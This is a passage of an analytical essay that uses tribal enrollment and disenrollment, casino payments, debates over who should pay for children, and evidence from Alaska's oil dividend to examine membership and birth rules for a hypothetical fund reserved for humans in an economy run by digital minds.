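Most tribal nations start from a *base roll*, a historical list of members. Under *lineal descent*, anyone who can trace their ancestry to a person on the roll may enroll. Under *blood quantum*, they also need a minimum fraction of recorded Native ancestry. The roll lists each person's fraction, and a child's fraction is the average of the parents' fractions. If a woman listed as full-blood has children with a man who has no recorded Native ancestry, their fraction is one half. If her descendants do the same, her grandchildren have one quarter and her great-grandchildren one eighth, so under a one-quarter rule the grandchildren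 are the last who can enroll.

The table starts with 100 founders whom the roll lists as full-blood. Every couple has two children, and outsiders who marry members have no recorded Native ancestry. In the last two columns, half the members of each generation marry outsiders and the rest marry other members at random.

| Generation | One-quarter rule, all marry out | One-quarter rule, half marry out | Lineal descent, half marry out |
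|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Children | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Grandchildren | 400 | 225 | 225 |
| Great-grandchildren | 0 | 238 | 338 |
| Fourth generation | 0 | 180 | 506 |
| Fifth generation | 0 | 108 | 759 |

A nation grows at first when its members marry outsiders. If each couple has two children, two members who marry outsiders have four children in total, rather than the two they would have if they married each other. Officials who looked only at the size of each generation would see no problem until the great-grandchildren were born.

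The decline is unavoidable if people keep marrying out. With two children per couple, the fractions in each generation add up to the same total as in the one before. For example, a parent with one half who marries an outsider has two children with one quarter each. The founders' fractions add up to 100, so no generation can have more than 400 people with at least a quarter each, and each child who falls below a quarter reduces the total held by members. Larger families would raise the total, but they wouldn't keep a family enrolled if every generation married out, because the great-grandchildren would have one eighth however many there were.

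Lineal descent has the opposite problem, since it can divide a fund among too many people. If each generation in turn drew on a fund of 200,000 units a year, the 759 people in the fifth generation would get 263 units each. Under the one-quarter rule, the 108 who still qualified would get about 1,850 each, because the rule would have excluded most of the founders' descendants.

Some nations count any Native ancestry toward enrollment, but others count only their own, which can exclude people whose ancestors were all Native. A child whose eight great-grandparents came from eight different nations would have one eighth ancestry from each, and could not join any nation that required one quarter of its own.

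Any mistake in the base roll also passes to later generations. If officials lower a man's recorded fraction from four quarters to three quarters, a grandson with no other Native ancestors falls from one quarter to three sixteenths and loses his place in a tribe that requires one quarter. Something similar happened to a member of the Omaha Tribe of Nebraska, according to *It makes you really not like your people* (2020).

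### How federal law spread blood quantum

The practice of counting fractions of ancestry came mostly from the federal government. *The Blood Line* (Rodriguez-Lonebear, 2021) traces its spread through a series of laws. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, which broke up reservations into private plots, federal agents assigned each person a fraction, often on poor evidence. Officials considered people of mixed ancestry more "competent" to sell their land, which helped settlers acquire it. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 then defined Indians partly as people with "one-half or more Indian blood", and the Bureau of Indian Affairs issued certificates stating each person's fraction. Federal agencies restricted many services to people with at least one-half or one-quarter Indian ancestry.

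Many nations adopted constitutions in the 1930s from federal templates. In the ICT opinion piece *Disenrollment is a tool of the colonizers*, the Native American lawyer Gabriel Galanda blames these templates for also introducing disenrollment. No federal law requires nations to use blood quantum today, but more than 200 have written old federal base rolls into their constitutions, while only 20 use a roll of their own. A nation seeking federal recognition has to produce a base roll, and officials have sometimes suggested changes to rolls that they thought included too many people.

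Rodriguez-Lonebear contrasts blood quantum with the "one-drop rule", which classified anyone with any African ancestry as Black. Both rules suited the society that wrote them, because the one-drop rule increased the number of people who could be enslaved and blood quantum reduced the number with a claim to land.

This history is a reason to be careful about who drafts the membership rule for a reserved human share. If digital minds had to give up resources for the share, they would keep more of those resources under a rule that seemed neutral but slowly reduced the number of members to zero. A limit on enhancement could do this if each generation were slightly more enhanced than the last. The first members would have no personal reason to object, since all of them would qualify.

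Governments can abandon blood quantum rules. Australia dropped them for Aboriginal people in the 1970s, and New Zealand did the same for Māori in the 1980s.

### What nations require now

Rodriguez-Lonebear looked for the enrollment rules of all 347 federally recognized nations outside Alaska and found them for 286, or 82%.

| Requirement for automatic enrollment | Nations | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
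| More than one quarter | 10 | 3% |
| One quarter | 114 | 40% |
| Less than one quarter | 43 | 15% |
| Lineal descent with no minimum | 90 | 31% |
| Descent and residence | 20 | 7% |
| Other | 9 | 3% |

A majority, 58%, still required a minimum fraction, but strict rules have become less common. Of 302 nations counted in 1987, 21 required more than a quarter and 98 set no minimum. By 2018, in a slightly smaller sample, 10 required more than a quarter and 110 set no minimum.

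Some nations' rules fit neither category neatly. The Pamunkey Indian Tribe, in Virginia, requires descent and social contact with members living on its reservation. The Kiowa Tribe requires a one-quarter blood quantum but counts descent from captives whom the Kiowa took into their society. The Mohegan Tribe, in Connecticut, uses lineal descent but won't enroll someone born from donated or purchased sperm or eggs unless it is clear that an enrolled member was going to raise the child. With this rule, the tribe has in effect answered one of the questions that assisted reproduction raises for a reserved share.

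Rodriguez-Lonebear also tested whether nations with casinos have stricter rules, as they might if members wanted to avoid sharing the money more widely. Since casino revenues are confidential, the study used gaming compacts, which are agreements with state governments that allow certain kinds of gambling. After adjusting for region, population and self-government, the model predicted that 29% of nations with a compact would use lineal descent, compared with 45% of those without one. Blood quantum thresholds of a quarter or more were almost equally common in the two groups, at 47% and 45%. Most of the difference was in thresholds below a quarter, at 18% and 5%.

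Of the three comparisons, only the one between lineal descent and thresholds below a quarter was statistically significant. That result depends heavily on the four nations in the sample that had a threshold below a quarter and no compact. Many of the rules also date from the 1930s, long before casinos. Rodriguez-Lonebear calls the finding preliminary, and it is weak evidence that gambling money makes nations tighten their rules for new members.

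### Who gets casino money

The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988 allows nations to spend net casino revenue on a few purposes, including government services and economic development. They can also pay some of it directly to members, only if the federal government has approved a plan for allocating the revenue. These payments are subject to federal income tax. Galanda (2022), in *Indian Gaming*, cites federal guidance that all enrolled members must receive the payments unless the nation has a reasonable justification for leaving some out.

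Most nations pay nothing. There were 574 recognized nations in 2024, and Galanda (2016), in *The Reluctant Watchdog*, counted 130 that made casino payments. Very large payments are rare, but a few nations make them. Crawford cites a family that lost more than $2.5 million per person, or about $227,000 a year, in the 11 years after a California nation expelled them.

The requirement to pay all members equally protects unpopular people while they are on the roll. But it may also give their opponents a reason to remove them, since the nation can't pay them less. In an opinion piece for the news site ICT, Galanda accuses tribal officials of often withholding payments from members who face disenrollment but are still on the roll, so that they can't afford to fight it.

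In principle, any majority could gain by expelling everyone else. If 51 members of a group of 100 expelled the other 49, their payments would rise by 96%. If 26 of the 51 then expelled the other 25, each would get almost four times the original amount. The Picayune Rancheria of the Chukchansi Indians, in California, has come closest to this pattern. It has expelled more people than any other tribal nation, and its membership fell from a peak of 1,800 to about 900 by 2014. Mary Martinez, a former vice chairwoman, was among roughly 600 people it expelled in 2007. The tribe then evicted her from tribal housing, and her husband lost his job at its casino. She blamed greed. Sitting leaders were also at risk. In 1999 the tribe's chairwoman lost her office, and two months later the tribe expelled her and 200 others.

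Expelling people can also destroy the income that the remaining members hoped to divide. Federal regulators closed the Chukchansi casino for fourteen months starting in 2014 because infighting had made it dangerous. The Nooksack Indian Tribe, in Washington State, fired dozens of members it was trying to expel, including people who had helped build its two casinos. Within months, one of the casinos faced closure because of $20 million in unpaid debt.

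### Do the payments cause expulsions?

Nobody keeps an official count of disenrollments. Galanda estimated in 2015 that more than 60 nations had expelled over 8,000 people. Axios' *Documentary tackles the rise of Native American disenrollments* (2025) puts the total at about 11,000 people from 80 nations over fifteen years.

Galanda and Dreveskracht think casino payments are the main reason nations expel members. Crawford supports this view with a list of 58 nations that had expelled members or were doing so in 2017. About 84% had gambling operations, compared with 44% of all recognized nations, and just over half made per capita payments, compared with less than a quarter of all nations.

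This comparison exaggerates the connection, because the total of 574 nations includes about 227 in Alaska, where casinos are rare. If all the nations with gambling and all those on the list are among the other 347, then about 72% of those 347 have gambling. Of the nations with gambling, 20% had expelled members, compared with 9% of the rest. Of the nations that make payments, 23% had expelled members, compared with 13% of the others. Expulsions are therefore about twice as common among nations with gambling or payments, which is still a substantial difference. But 100 of the 130 nations that pay their members weren't on the list.

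Casinos might also be common among these nations for some other reason. For example, a divided nation might be more likely both to make a deal with a casino developer and to expel people. In one study, Anna Malinovskaya tries to rule out such explanations using *instrumental variables*, which are factors that influence whether a nation has a casino but shouldn't otherwise affect expulsions. She uses a machine-learning method to choose them from facts about each reservation's location, such as its distance from a city, an interstate highway, or the border of a state without casinos. In effect, she uses location to predict which nations have casinos, then checks whether those nations have more expulsions. She finds a large and statistically significant effect.

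The size of the effect is unclear. Turtle Talk, a law blog, reproduced the abstract under the headline *New Scholarship Shows Tribes with Gaming Operations are 30% More Likely to Disenroll Members*. The 30% could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If 9% of nations without casinos expel people, the rate for nations with casinos would be about 12% on the first reading and 39% on the second. The abstract gives no number that would show which is correct. It also defines the problem more broadly than disenrollment, including nations that banned members or refused to enroll eligible people.

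Malinovskaya acknowledges two limits. Malinovskaya found no instrument for per capita payments, so the study tests the effect of casinos, which also bring jobs to hand out and contracts to fight over. In the full sample of 327 nations, the instruments also failed a standard test of whether they predict casinos well enough to give reliable estimates. Malinovskaya finds it encouraging that simpler methods and several smaller samples gave consistent results.

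A reservation's location might also affect expulsions in ways unrelated to casinos. People who live near a city may be more likely to marry outsiders, which could lead to more disputes about ancestry. About half the nations on the 2017 list are in California, so some of the pattern may reflect that state's history.

Money can't explain every case, since at least eight nations on the list had no gambling. Crawford suggests that their members might have been hoping for a casino later, or that the cause might have been a power struggle, a personal feud or racial ideas about who is really Native.

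Casino money also affects who claims to be Native. *American Indian Casinos and Native American Self-Identification* (Antman and Duncan, 2023) found that when states allowed tribal casinos, people with American Indian ancestors became more likely to identify as Native American, especially those with stronger ancestral ties. People with no such ancestry became less likely to do so, the opposite of what one would expect if the money had attracted impostors. But identifying as Native on a survey is much easier than enrolling in a nation, and many of these people may never have applied to enroll.

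### The Northern Utes

In 1950, long before casinos, the federal government awarded the Northern Utes, in Utah, $17.5 million for land they had lost. At the government's insistence, the tribe paid each member $1,000, according to Galanda's article for ICT. Within a few years, the payments had reached roughly $11,000 per member. A group who called themselves "full-bloods" began pressing to remove the "mixed-bloods", and in 1954 Congress passed a law that required members to have at least one-half Ute ancestry and more than one-half Native ancestry in total. About 500 people lost their membership.

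Although the order of events fits the theory that payments lead to expulsions, Congress did the expelling and had its own reason. The federal government was then pursuing a policy called *termination*, which aimed to end its obligations to Native nations, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs encouraged the split as a first step. In 1985 a federal judge found that Congress had set the ancestry requirement to separate the mixed-bloods so that it could terminate its obligations to them. The payments may still have given one group of Utes a reason to want the others gone.

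With a reserved human share, members who want a larger payment and outsiders who want to owe less could agree on a smaller class, which is more worrying than greed alone. In the Ute case, members divided a sum that was already fixed, while the government's future obligations depended partly on how many Utes it recognized, so both sides could benefit from a smaller count.

### Correcting a roll without abusing it

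Nations that remove members usually say they are correcting mistakes. Some say they need to remove non-Indigenous people from their records, and others cite fraud, clerical errors, too little recorded ancestry or enrollment in two nations at once. These can be serious concerns. A nation that could never correct its roll would have to keep paying someone who had enrolled with a forged birth certificate.

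Galanda and Dreveskracht distinguish setting the criteria for membership from taking membership away from someone who has already met them. They consider setting criteria part of a nation's inherent sovereignty, but they argue that federal law created the power to remove members, and point out that no traditional Native language is known to have a word for it. The distinction is useful even for people who reject this history, because a member of forty years may lose her house and job if she is removed, while a rejected applicant loses something she hoped for.

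The official reasons for removing members aren't always convincing. In 2022, the Chukchansi government expelled 60 to 70 people on the eve of a council election, in a dispute over whether their ancestry entitled them to membership. Shortly before resigning, the government's own attorney had written that the tribe's constitution plainly entitled them to remain. The Rincon Band of Luiseño Indians, in California, removed at least nine people after a non-Native anthropologist audited its membership roll.

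The threat of removal can also silence people who are never removed. A person connected with the Robinson Rancheria, in California, said members were afraid to talk to opponents of the tribal council because they might be targeted next. Forty Nooksack members alleged in court that the tribe had expelled them for supporting others it was trying to remove.

Crawford, an enrolled member of the Forest County Potawatomi Community, proposes that nations limit their own power to remove members by borrowing international norms on when a state may revoke citizenship. Crawford doesn't want federal courts to take over these decisions. Fraud, and perhaps dual enrollment, could justify removal in narrow circumstances, but too little recorded ancestry could not. The nation would have to meet a high burden of proof, because removal upsets people's lives and often brings no clear benefit. Crawford also considers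 time limits for challenging someone's membership.

Some tribes have removed a far larger share of their members than states have. The Chukchansi removed more than half of their peak membership between 1992 and 2016. Britain revoked the citizenship of at least 373 people between 2006 and 2017, or about one person in every 190,000, and that was more than Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands combined.

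Time limits and a high burden of proof make expulsion harder, but they don't remove the financial motive for it. A fund could weaken that motive by paying the accused until any appeal was over, and then by keeping a removed member's share out of the pool that the other members divide. Appeals would also be fairer if the judges had nothing to gain from the outcome. Several writers have proposed that Native nations run joint courts, so that judges from other nations could hear a case without involving the federal government. If the share reserved for humans were split into several funds, members of one fund could likewise judge disputes in another.

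### Where the comparison fails

Native nations are peoples, and most existed long before anyone set up a fund for their members. Many signed treaties giving up land in return for promises from the United States, and much of the money they have since received is payment for what they lost. Such a claim belongs to the nation, so it doesn't end when the signers die. Humans with a reserved share might have no comparable agreement with digital minds and no earlier loss to be compensated for.

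Belonging to a nation has also traditionally involved duties to relatives. In the lecture *Indian Gaming*, Galanda quotes the Dakota writer Ella Deloria as saying that everyone born a Dakota belonged and "nobody need be left outside". Many nations make no payments, and people still care about belonging to them. The Association of American Indian Physicians has warned that losing one's cultural identity can lead to grief, depression and anxiety. Someone who lost a place in a reserved human share might miss the income without feeling that they had lost their relatives or their history.

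Humans denied a reserved share could be worse off financially than people expelled from a tribal nation. An expelled member is still an American citizen and can look for work elsewhere. If wages had fallen to the cost of running a machine, a human without a share might have no other means of support.

It is also risky to draw conclusions about human nature from this history, because the federal government supplied most of the base rolls, promoted blood quantum and sometimes insisted on payments. Nobody knows how many expulsions there would have been if nations had designed these institutions themselves. It is unclear whether a fund for billions of strangers would have the same problems as a nation of 900 people, where a council member may know which family she wants to remove. The fund's members would have fewer personal feuds to settle, but also fewer relatives among the people they were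 voting to exclude.

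## Should each birth reduce everyone else's share?

Each birth lowers everyone else's payment, just as expelling a member raises it. The reduction is easy to calculate, but philosophers disagree about who should bear it.

### Where a newborn's share comes from

Suppose *N* members divide a fixed pool of *S* units a year equally, so each gets *S*/*N*. After one birth, each gets *S*/(*N* + 1). Each existing member therefore loses:

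*S*/*N* − *S*/(*N* + 1) = *S*/(*N*(*N* + 1))

Multiplying that loss by the *N* people who bear it gives *S*/(*N* + 1), which is exactly the newborn's share.

If 100 members share 200,000 units equally and two of them have a child, dividing the units again to include the child gives the child 1,980.20. The parents lose 39.60 units between them, so their household gains 1,940.60 overall. The other 98 members provide 98% of the child's share.

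The parents bear only 2/*N* of the loss, which is tiny in a large class. If eight billion members each received 2,000 units a year, the two parents would together lose about half a millionth of a unit a year from a birth. Nobody would notice the loss from a single birth, but across all members it would total about 2,000 units a year, or 160,000 over an 80-year life. If membership grew by 1%, everyone would lose about 20 units a year.

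Lee and Miller (1990), in *Population Policy and Externalities to Childbearing*, call this effect "reproductive dilution of collective wealth". They count it among the externalities of having children, which are costs and benefits to society that don't reach the parents directly or pass through markets. Without externalities, they argue, informed parents who care about their children's future should choose family sizes that also suit society. Under an equal division, the family sizes parents choose may no longer suit society. The table shows what one of 50 couples has left each year after paying living costs of 1,000 units for each family member.

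| | The other 49 couples have no children | The other 49 couples have one child each |
|---|---|---|
| This couple has no child | 2,000 | 685 |
| This couple has one child | 2,941 | 1,000 |

The couple has more money left with a child, whatever the others do. But if all 50 couples have one, each has 1,000 units left instead of 2,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone makes the choice that pays them best and all end up worse off. The dilemma depends on parents being able to spend the child's share. If the fund held the share until the child grew up, the first couple to have a baby would have only 960 units left. People also have children for reasons other than money, so the table doesn't predict how many they would have.

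### When growth makes up for births

If the pool grows at rate *g* and membership at rate *m*, each share is multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *m*) every year. Shares shrink if membership grows faster than the pool. With 2% growth in the pool and 1% in membership, a share of 2,000 units would almost double in 70 years, to 3,986. If membership grew at 3% instead, the share would fall to 1,010 units, barely enough to live on.

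Even in a fast-growing fund, members would have more if fewer people shared it. A newcomer reduces the others' shares unless they add at least one full share to the pool. If *N* members split *S* units a year and a newcomer adds *x* units a year, each member gets (*S* + *x*)/(*N* + 1), which is at least the old share only when *x* is at least *S*/*N*. Many children add that much today by growing up to work and pay taxes. In an economy where machines do nearly all the work, a human child might add almost nothing.

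### Should parents provide the share?

Egalitarian theories of justice usually assume that parents and non-parents should split the cost of children. Olsaretti (2017) points out in *Children as negative externalities?* that these theories don't defend this assumption. The rival view, *Parental Provision*, holds that parents should pay the full cost whenever their children would otherwise leave other people worse off. Its defenders include Bruce Ackerman, Eric Rakowski, Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, and Steiner and Vallentyne.

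Steiner and Vallentyne imagine two adults who each hold 30 of the world's 60 units. If one of them uses up 20, he can't reasonably demand half of the 40 that remain. They think it would be just as implausible for him to create a third adult and then claim that all three should have 20. He had a right to an equal share at the start, not to an equal share forever. Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, compares what happens over two generations, assuming for simplicity that each person has one parent:

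| | Non-parent | Parent | Child | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | | |
| Everyone pays, after the child | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| Everyone pays, after the grandchild | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Parents pay, after the child | 30 | 0 | 30 | |
| Parents pay, after the grandchild | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The argument assumes that people should bear the costs of their own free choices, which *Parental justice* (2025) describes as the typical starting point for this debate. It also assumes that the state shouldn't favor one idea of a good life over others that reasonable people hold. On these assumptions, a man who spends his share on a child has no more right to ask his neighbors for a second share than a man who spends his on a yacht.

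Parental Provision is harder on parents than the splitting rule, under which the child gets less than a full share. Under Parental Provision, the child of two members gets a full 2,000 units and the parents live on 1,000 each. They would need savings to have a second child, and if every couple stopped at one, each generation would be half the size of the one before.

Still, the view doesn't rule out population growth. Ackerman imagines a million people on a spaceship with a million grains of manna, an all-purpose resource. They may have two million children, provided they invest the manna so that it grows to at least two million grains by the time the children come of age.

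Olsaretti objects that if only parents owe children their shares, each of us can claim a fair share only from our own parents. Childless people would owe nothing to their fellow citizens or to future generations. Suppose both adults in the example die, and the parent's child then appears, already grown. The childless adult could have used up all 30 units without wronging the child, because only the parent had to leave anything. A childless person could likewise pollute as much as he liked without doing future people an injustice. Olsaretti thinks this abandons a central egalitarian commitment, that citizens share one another's fate.

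Defenders can reply that everybody must help when parents can't pay. Olsaretti accepts this reply, but notes that defenders must then regard the arrangement as an injustice to non-parents, which society tolerates to avoid a greater injustice to the child. That seems a reasonable view of a couple who have six children they can't support. The harder problem is the practical one that parents have less reason to provide for a child themselves if they know the fund will support the child anyway.

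Defenders of Parental Provision agree that every child has a right to a full share and dispute only who should provide it. People sometimes argue against them that children shouldn't suffer for their parents' choices, but that argument works much better against a closed cohort or the splitting rule, both of which can leave a child with too little.

### Do children benefit everyone?

Olsaretti's other objection is that most of the wealth people divide today comes from working together, which can continue only if each generation raises another. Non-parents who claim a fair share of this wealth are claiming some of the benefits of other people's children, so it would be inconsistent for them to refuse the costs of raising those children. For example, a universal pension lets childless retirees live on taxes paid by other people's children, so justice to parents may require everyone to help raise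 children.

Non-parents could avoid the inconsistency by giving up their claim to the benefits and comparing their position with a world in which they gained nothing from anyone's children. But very few births would make them worse off than they would be in that world, so Parental Provision would allow almost unlimited population growth, the opposite of what many of its supporters want.

This objection is much weaker against a reserved human share, because the share's income would come from machines, and perhaps from stars, rather than from the next generation's labor. Olsaretti grants that the case for Parental Provision may seem defensible when non-parents claim only what they would have had if nobody had children. Members of a machine-funded pool are much closer to that position than today's taxpayers are. Younger members might help defend the share against outsiders, but a few could do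 that about as well as many.

A different argument for sharing the cost works even if children add nothing to the pool. *What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* (2014) suggests that each generation as a whole has a duty to have children and raise them well, and that parents may be fulfilling it even if their child leaves everyone else worse off. Everyone would then owe a fair part of the work and the expense. This argument fits a share meant to let biological humans go on existing. The best reply is that the duty ends once there are enough children. The duty supports sharing the cost of about two children per couple, but it gives a childless member little reason to pay for another couple's seventh.

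A whole society could also provide for its new members out of its own share. Olsaretti describes an example from John Rawls in which two peoples start with equal resources and populations. One encourages women to take paid work, its population stops growing and it becomes richer. The other ends up with large families and less wealth. Rawls thinks it would be unjust to make the richer people compensate the poorer one. If nations divided the human share among themselves at the founding, births in one country would not reduce shares in another. But a girl born in the faster-growing country would receive less because of policies other people chose before she existed.

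### Putting a price on a birth

In *Calculation of a Population Externality*, Bohn and Stuart (2015) estimate how much a birth costs other people when everyone depends on a fixed resource, which in their model is permission to emit greenhouse gases. The government learns that emissions above a certain level would cause a catastrophe, so it caps them permanently, auctions permits and pays everyone an equal part of the revenue. Each extra person in the next generation reduces what the others receive. Parents care about how well their own children live, but ignore the effect on other people's children when deciding how many to have.

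Bohn and Stuart compare two futures with the same cap on emissions. In one, people choose their family size without a tax. In the other, the government taxes each child by the amount that the child and all the child's descendants cost other people, and returns the money in equal payments. The model matches world growth in population, output and emissions between 1990 and 2005. The main case freezes emissions at their level when the danger becomes known.

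The tax starts at 11% of income per person for each child and eventually reaches 21.1%. At American incomes, the later rate comes to about $10,000 a year for 30 years, on top of the roughly $13,000 a year that a child already costs in money and lost work. Without the tax, the population ends up almost four times as large, and income per person is 43% lower.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

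| Assumption | Long-run tax per child, as a percentage of income per person |
|---|---|
| Main case | 21.1% |
| Cutting emissions costs less | 18.0% |
| Parents care less about how well off each child is | 6.8% |
| Birth rates would otherwise be at replacement level | 5.1% |
| Birth rates respond little to income | 95.7% |
| Clean technology can supply 60% of output | 0% |

Birth rates have fallen a lot since 2005, so the 5.1% figure is now more relevant. The 0% case shows that the cost eventually disappears if people no longer depend on the fixed resource, although the tax first reaches almost 10%.

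The calculation also covers only one externality, so it doesn't establish 21.1% as the right tax on a child born today. Bohn and Stuart acknowledge that larger populations may produce more useful knowledge and that children's taxes support other people's parents. The economist David Friedman tried to add up the good and bad effects of a birth in *An Externality Exercise*, but his estimates were too imprecise to show whether the total was positive or negative.

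A reserved share would remove some of this uncertainty, but in an unwelcome way. In the main case with the tax, permits eventually account for 36.5% of output and people earn the rest, so a new person brings labor as well as a claim on the revenue. If human wages had collapsed, a new member would bring only the claim, and the other members would together lose one full share each year.

As an alternative to the tax, Bohn and Stuart mention giving people permanent private ownership of the permit revenue. Parents would then take into account that their descendants would have to divide whatever the family owned. Splitting shares by family line works the same way. Bohn and Stuart doubt that any government could guarantee such ownership, because a later one could take the revenue back. The same doubt applies to a human share meant to last thousands of years.

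### Paying before the birth

Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who wants to create a digital mind to first set aside an endowment large enough to give it an adequate life without further help. Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar bond, which parents could presumably get back if they supported the child themselves, whereas an endowment would belong to the child.

If investments earn 5% a year, an endowment of 20 units would support a digital mind that needs 1 unit a year, and an endowment of 20,000 would support a human who needs 1,000. Like a bond, these endowments would cover only living costs. If a new mind also drew a full share, its makers would have to pay 40,000 units into the fund to protect the pool, because that amount would earn the 2,000 a year that a newcomer has to bring in.

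Few human parents could pay that much. A couple who saved all 2,000 of their spare units each year from age 20, at 5% interest, could afford their first child at about 34 and their second at about 48.

The price is also too high when members die, because a life-interest share returns to the pool at death and can then support a baby. A growing pool can support more births. Without cutting anyone's payment, a fund can cover as many births each year as there are deaths, plus the pool's growth rate times the membership. With 100 members, 1.25 deaths a year and 2% growth, that is 3.25 births.

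These are the "free" births that Bostrom and colleagues would allow without an endowment. If the fund grew by 2% a year and a generation took 30 years, the average couple could have about 3.6 children without reducing anyone's share. The world average today is a little over two, so most biological parents would never need an endowment. If the fund didn't grow, each couple could have two free births, or none if members also stopped dying.

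A fund that included digital minds would need a quota to divide the free births fairly. If it gave them to whoever applied first, one upload could immediately use up the whole year's supply. A lifetime allowance of one child each wouldn't work either, because a copy could use its allowance as soon as it started running, and so could the copy it made. The allowance would have to build up over calendar time. At 2% growth, a member who never died could earn one free birth every 50 years. The fund could let human couples use theirs early, since they can't wait until old age to have children.

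### Can the same rules apply to human parents?

Shulman and Bostrom recognize that the limits they consider for digital minds would infringe reproductive liberty if a state imposed them on humans. Olsaretti describes this liberty as protecting people from coercion and from policies that aim to make having children prohibitively expensive. But it has limits, including parents' duties to the children they create and other people's equal right to have children. John Stuart Mill thought the limits were much tighter, and that a state could legitimately forbid couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family.

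Most couples could not afford to pay 40,000 units before the first birth, even if no law forbade them to have children. Permits raise a worse problem, because the state has to respond when a woman becomes pregnant without one. Officials can refuse to provide hardware for an unauthorized copy until its maker has paid, but no decent government could end or prevent a pregnancy by force. With humans, a fund can in practice only decide who pays after the child is born.

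Advance payment would also favor the rich, since couples with private fortunes could pay it while poor couples would remain childless or have children who received no share. A fund that exists because humans can't earn a living shouldn't exclude the poorest children. It would be better to give every human child a full share from birth, whatever the parents had paid, and let everyone bear the cost of children within the allowance.

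The fund could charge parents for children beyond the allowance, but it wouldn't recover much of the cost. Suppose a couple has one child beyond the allowance, and the fund takes half of their spare 2,000 units a year for 18 years. That brings in 18,000 units, about a ninth of the 160,000 the child will draw over a lifetime. It would also leave less money for the child's brothers and sisters. Charging the parents' estates instead would spare the children while they were growing up but reduce their inheritance.

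Humans reproduce slowly, so giving each child a share of the pool would reduce the other members' shares only modestly. If five of the 50 couples had four children instead of two, the class would have ten extra members, and each share would fall from 2,000 units to 1,818. Members who copied themselves quickly would exhaust the pool, so the fund would have to require them to endow each copy in advance or split their own shares with their copies.

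The rule could depend on how quickly someone creates new members rather than on biology. The fund could guarantee a full share to any new member whose maker had created no more than, say, one other in the past year. A human who used a machine to produce many babies would soon lose the guarantee for new ones, while an upload that raised one child every ten years would keep it.

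## Do per-person payments lead people to have more children?

An equal division rewards couples for having children whenever a child's share is worth more than the child costs. How much this would shrink other members' payments depends on how many more children people would have in response. The best evidence comes from Alaska's yearly oil dividend, which parents also receive for their children. *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation* (Luo and Zhou, 2026) reports that the 2024 dividend was $1,702 per person, so a couple with three children received $8,510.

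### Two studies of Alaska's dividend

Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly (2024) estimated how Alaska's dividend, which began in 1982, affected births. They used *synthetic control*, which combines other states in proportions that make the mixture resemble Alaska before the dividend. Births in the mixture after the dividend began serve as an estimate of what Alaska's would have been without it. From 1982 to 1988, Alaska had on average 11.3 more births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 than the mixture, an increase of 13.1%. Births rose by 12.4% among women aged 20 to 24, by 14.3% among those aged 25 to 34 and by 16.9% among those aged 35 to 44. Teenage births and abortions didn't change, which suggests that the extra births were planned.

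*Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility* (Cowan and Douds, 2022) relies instead on changes in the size of the dividend, which has ranged from about $300 to over $2,000. Cowan and Douds estimate that the birth rate would be 86.53 per 1,000 women after two average payments, 8% higher than the 80.03 after two minimum ones. Births rose one and two years after a larger payment. Disadvantaged women responded most, and first births increased more than later ones. Like Yonzan and colleagues, Cowan and Douds found no effect on abortions.

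The two estimates are compatible. The 13% compares having a dividend with having none, while the 8% compares an average dividend with a small one, so it should be lower. It is less clear who had the extra children. Yonzan and colleagues found that women had their children closer together, which is only possible for women with more than one child, whereas Cowan and Douds found the largest effect on first births. Both could be right, but the finding about spacing may be fragile. *Casino-based cash transfers and fertility among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians* (Singh, Gemmill and Bruckner, 2023) reports that a 2020 version of Yonzan and colleagues' study found no change in the gap between births.

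Other changes in Alaska at the time make the dividend's effect harder to isolate. Workers had moved there in the 1970s to build an oil pipeline, which affected birth rates just before the dividend began, and a synthetic control depends on those years. The state also abolished its income tax in 1980, which left families with more money. The dividend might also have attracted couples who wanted children, or kept them from leaving, although Luo and Zhou note that earlier researchers found no evidence of this. These problems are less serious for Cowan and Douds, because the size of each year's payment doesn't depend on what individual Alaskans do. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the dividend raised births in the short run.

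### Earlier children or more children?

A higher birth rate doesn't show that people are having larger families, because they may just be having children earlier. Suppose 100 women turn 30 every year and each has her only child at 30. Then a new payment persuades women to have the child at 28. In the first year, the women who are 28, 29 and 30 all give birth, so there are 300 births. The next year there are 100 again, and every woman still has one child. Demographers call a change in timing a *tempo* effect and a change in lifetime births a *quantum* effect.

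Luo and Zhou separate the two using a large government survey of American households from 1976 to 2025. They grouped women by year of birth, then estimated how much the dividend changed each group's births at each age, compared with the rest of the United States. They split these estimates into a lifetime effect for each group and a timing pattern shared by all groups. The dividend raised births most among women in their early twenties, and its effect was lowest among women in their mid-thirties, as one would expect if many women were having children earlier but not having more of them.

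Women born in the late 1960s, who could receive the dividend for most of their childbearing years, had the largest increase in lifetime births. Luo and Zhou put the gain for the early groups at about 0.1 children per woman. For women born since 1980, the estimated effect is close to zero, though many may still have children. The method assumes that the dividend shifted the timing of births in the same way for every generation. A statistical test found no evidence against this, but it couldn't rule out every way the assumption might fail.

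The 16.9% rise among women aged 35 to 44 is compatible with the timing pattern. Women of that age have relatively few babies, so a large percentage increase adds few births, and the estimate covers only the dividend's first years.

If people had children earlier, each person's payment from a reserved human share would shrink even if nobody had more children. Suppose the fund's 100 members live to 80 and exactly replace themselves. If they had their children at 28 on average instead of 30, more generations would be alive at once. Membership would eventually average about 107, and each share would fall from 2,000 units to 1,867 and then stay there.

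An increase in lifetime births has no such limit. With 2.1 children per couple instead of two, membership would grow by 5% a generation and reach 163 after ten generations. That is slow enough that a pool growing by 0.16% a year could cover all the newcomers without reducing anyone's payment.

### Payments for each child

Payments can raise births in two ways. They increase people's incomes, so people can afford more children, which economists call an *income effect*. A payment for each child also makes children cheaper, which is a *price effect*. Alaska's dividend combines the two, since parents receive their own payments as well as their children's.

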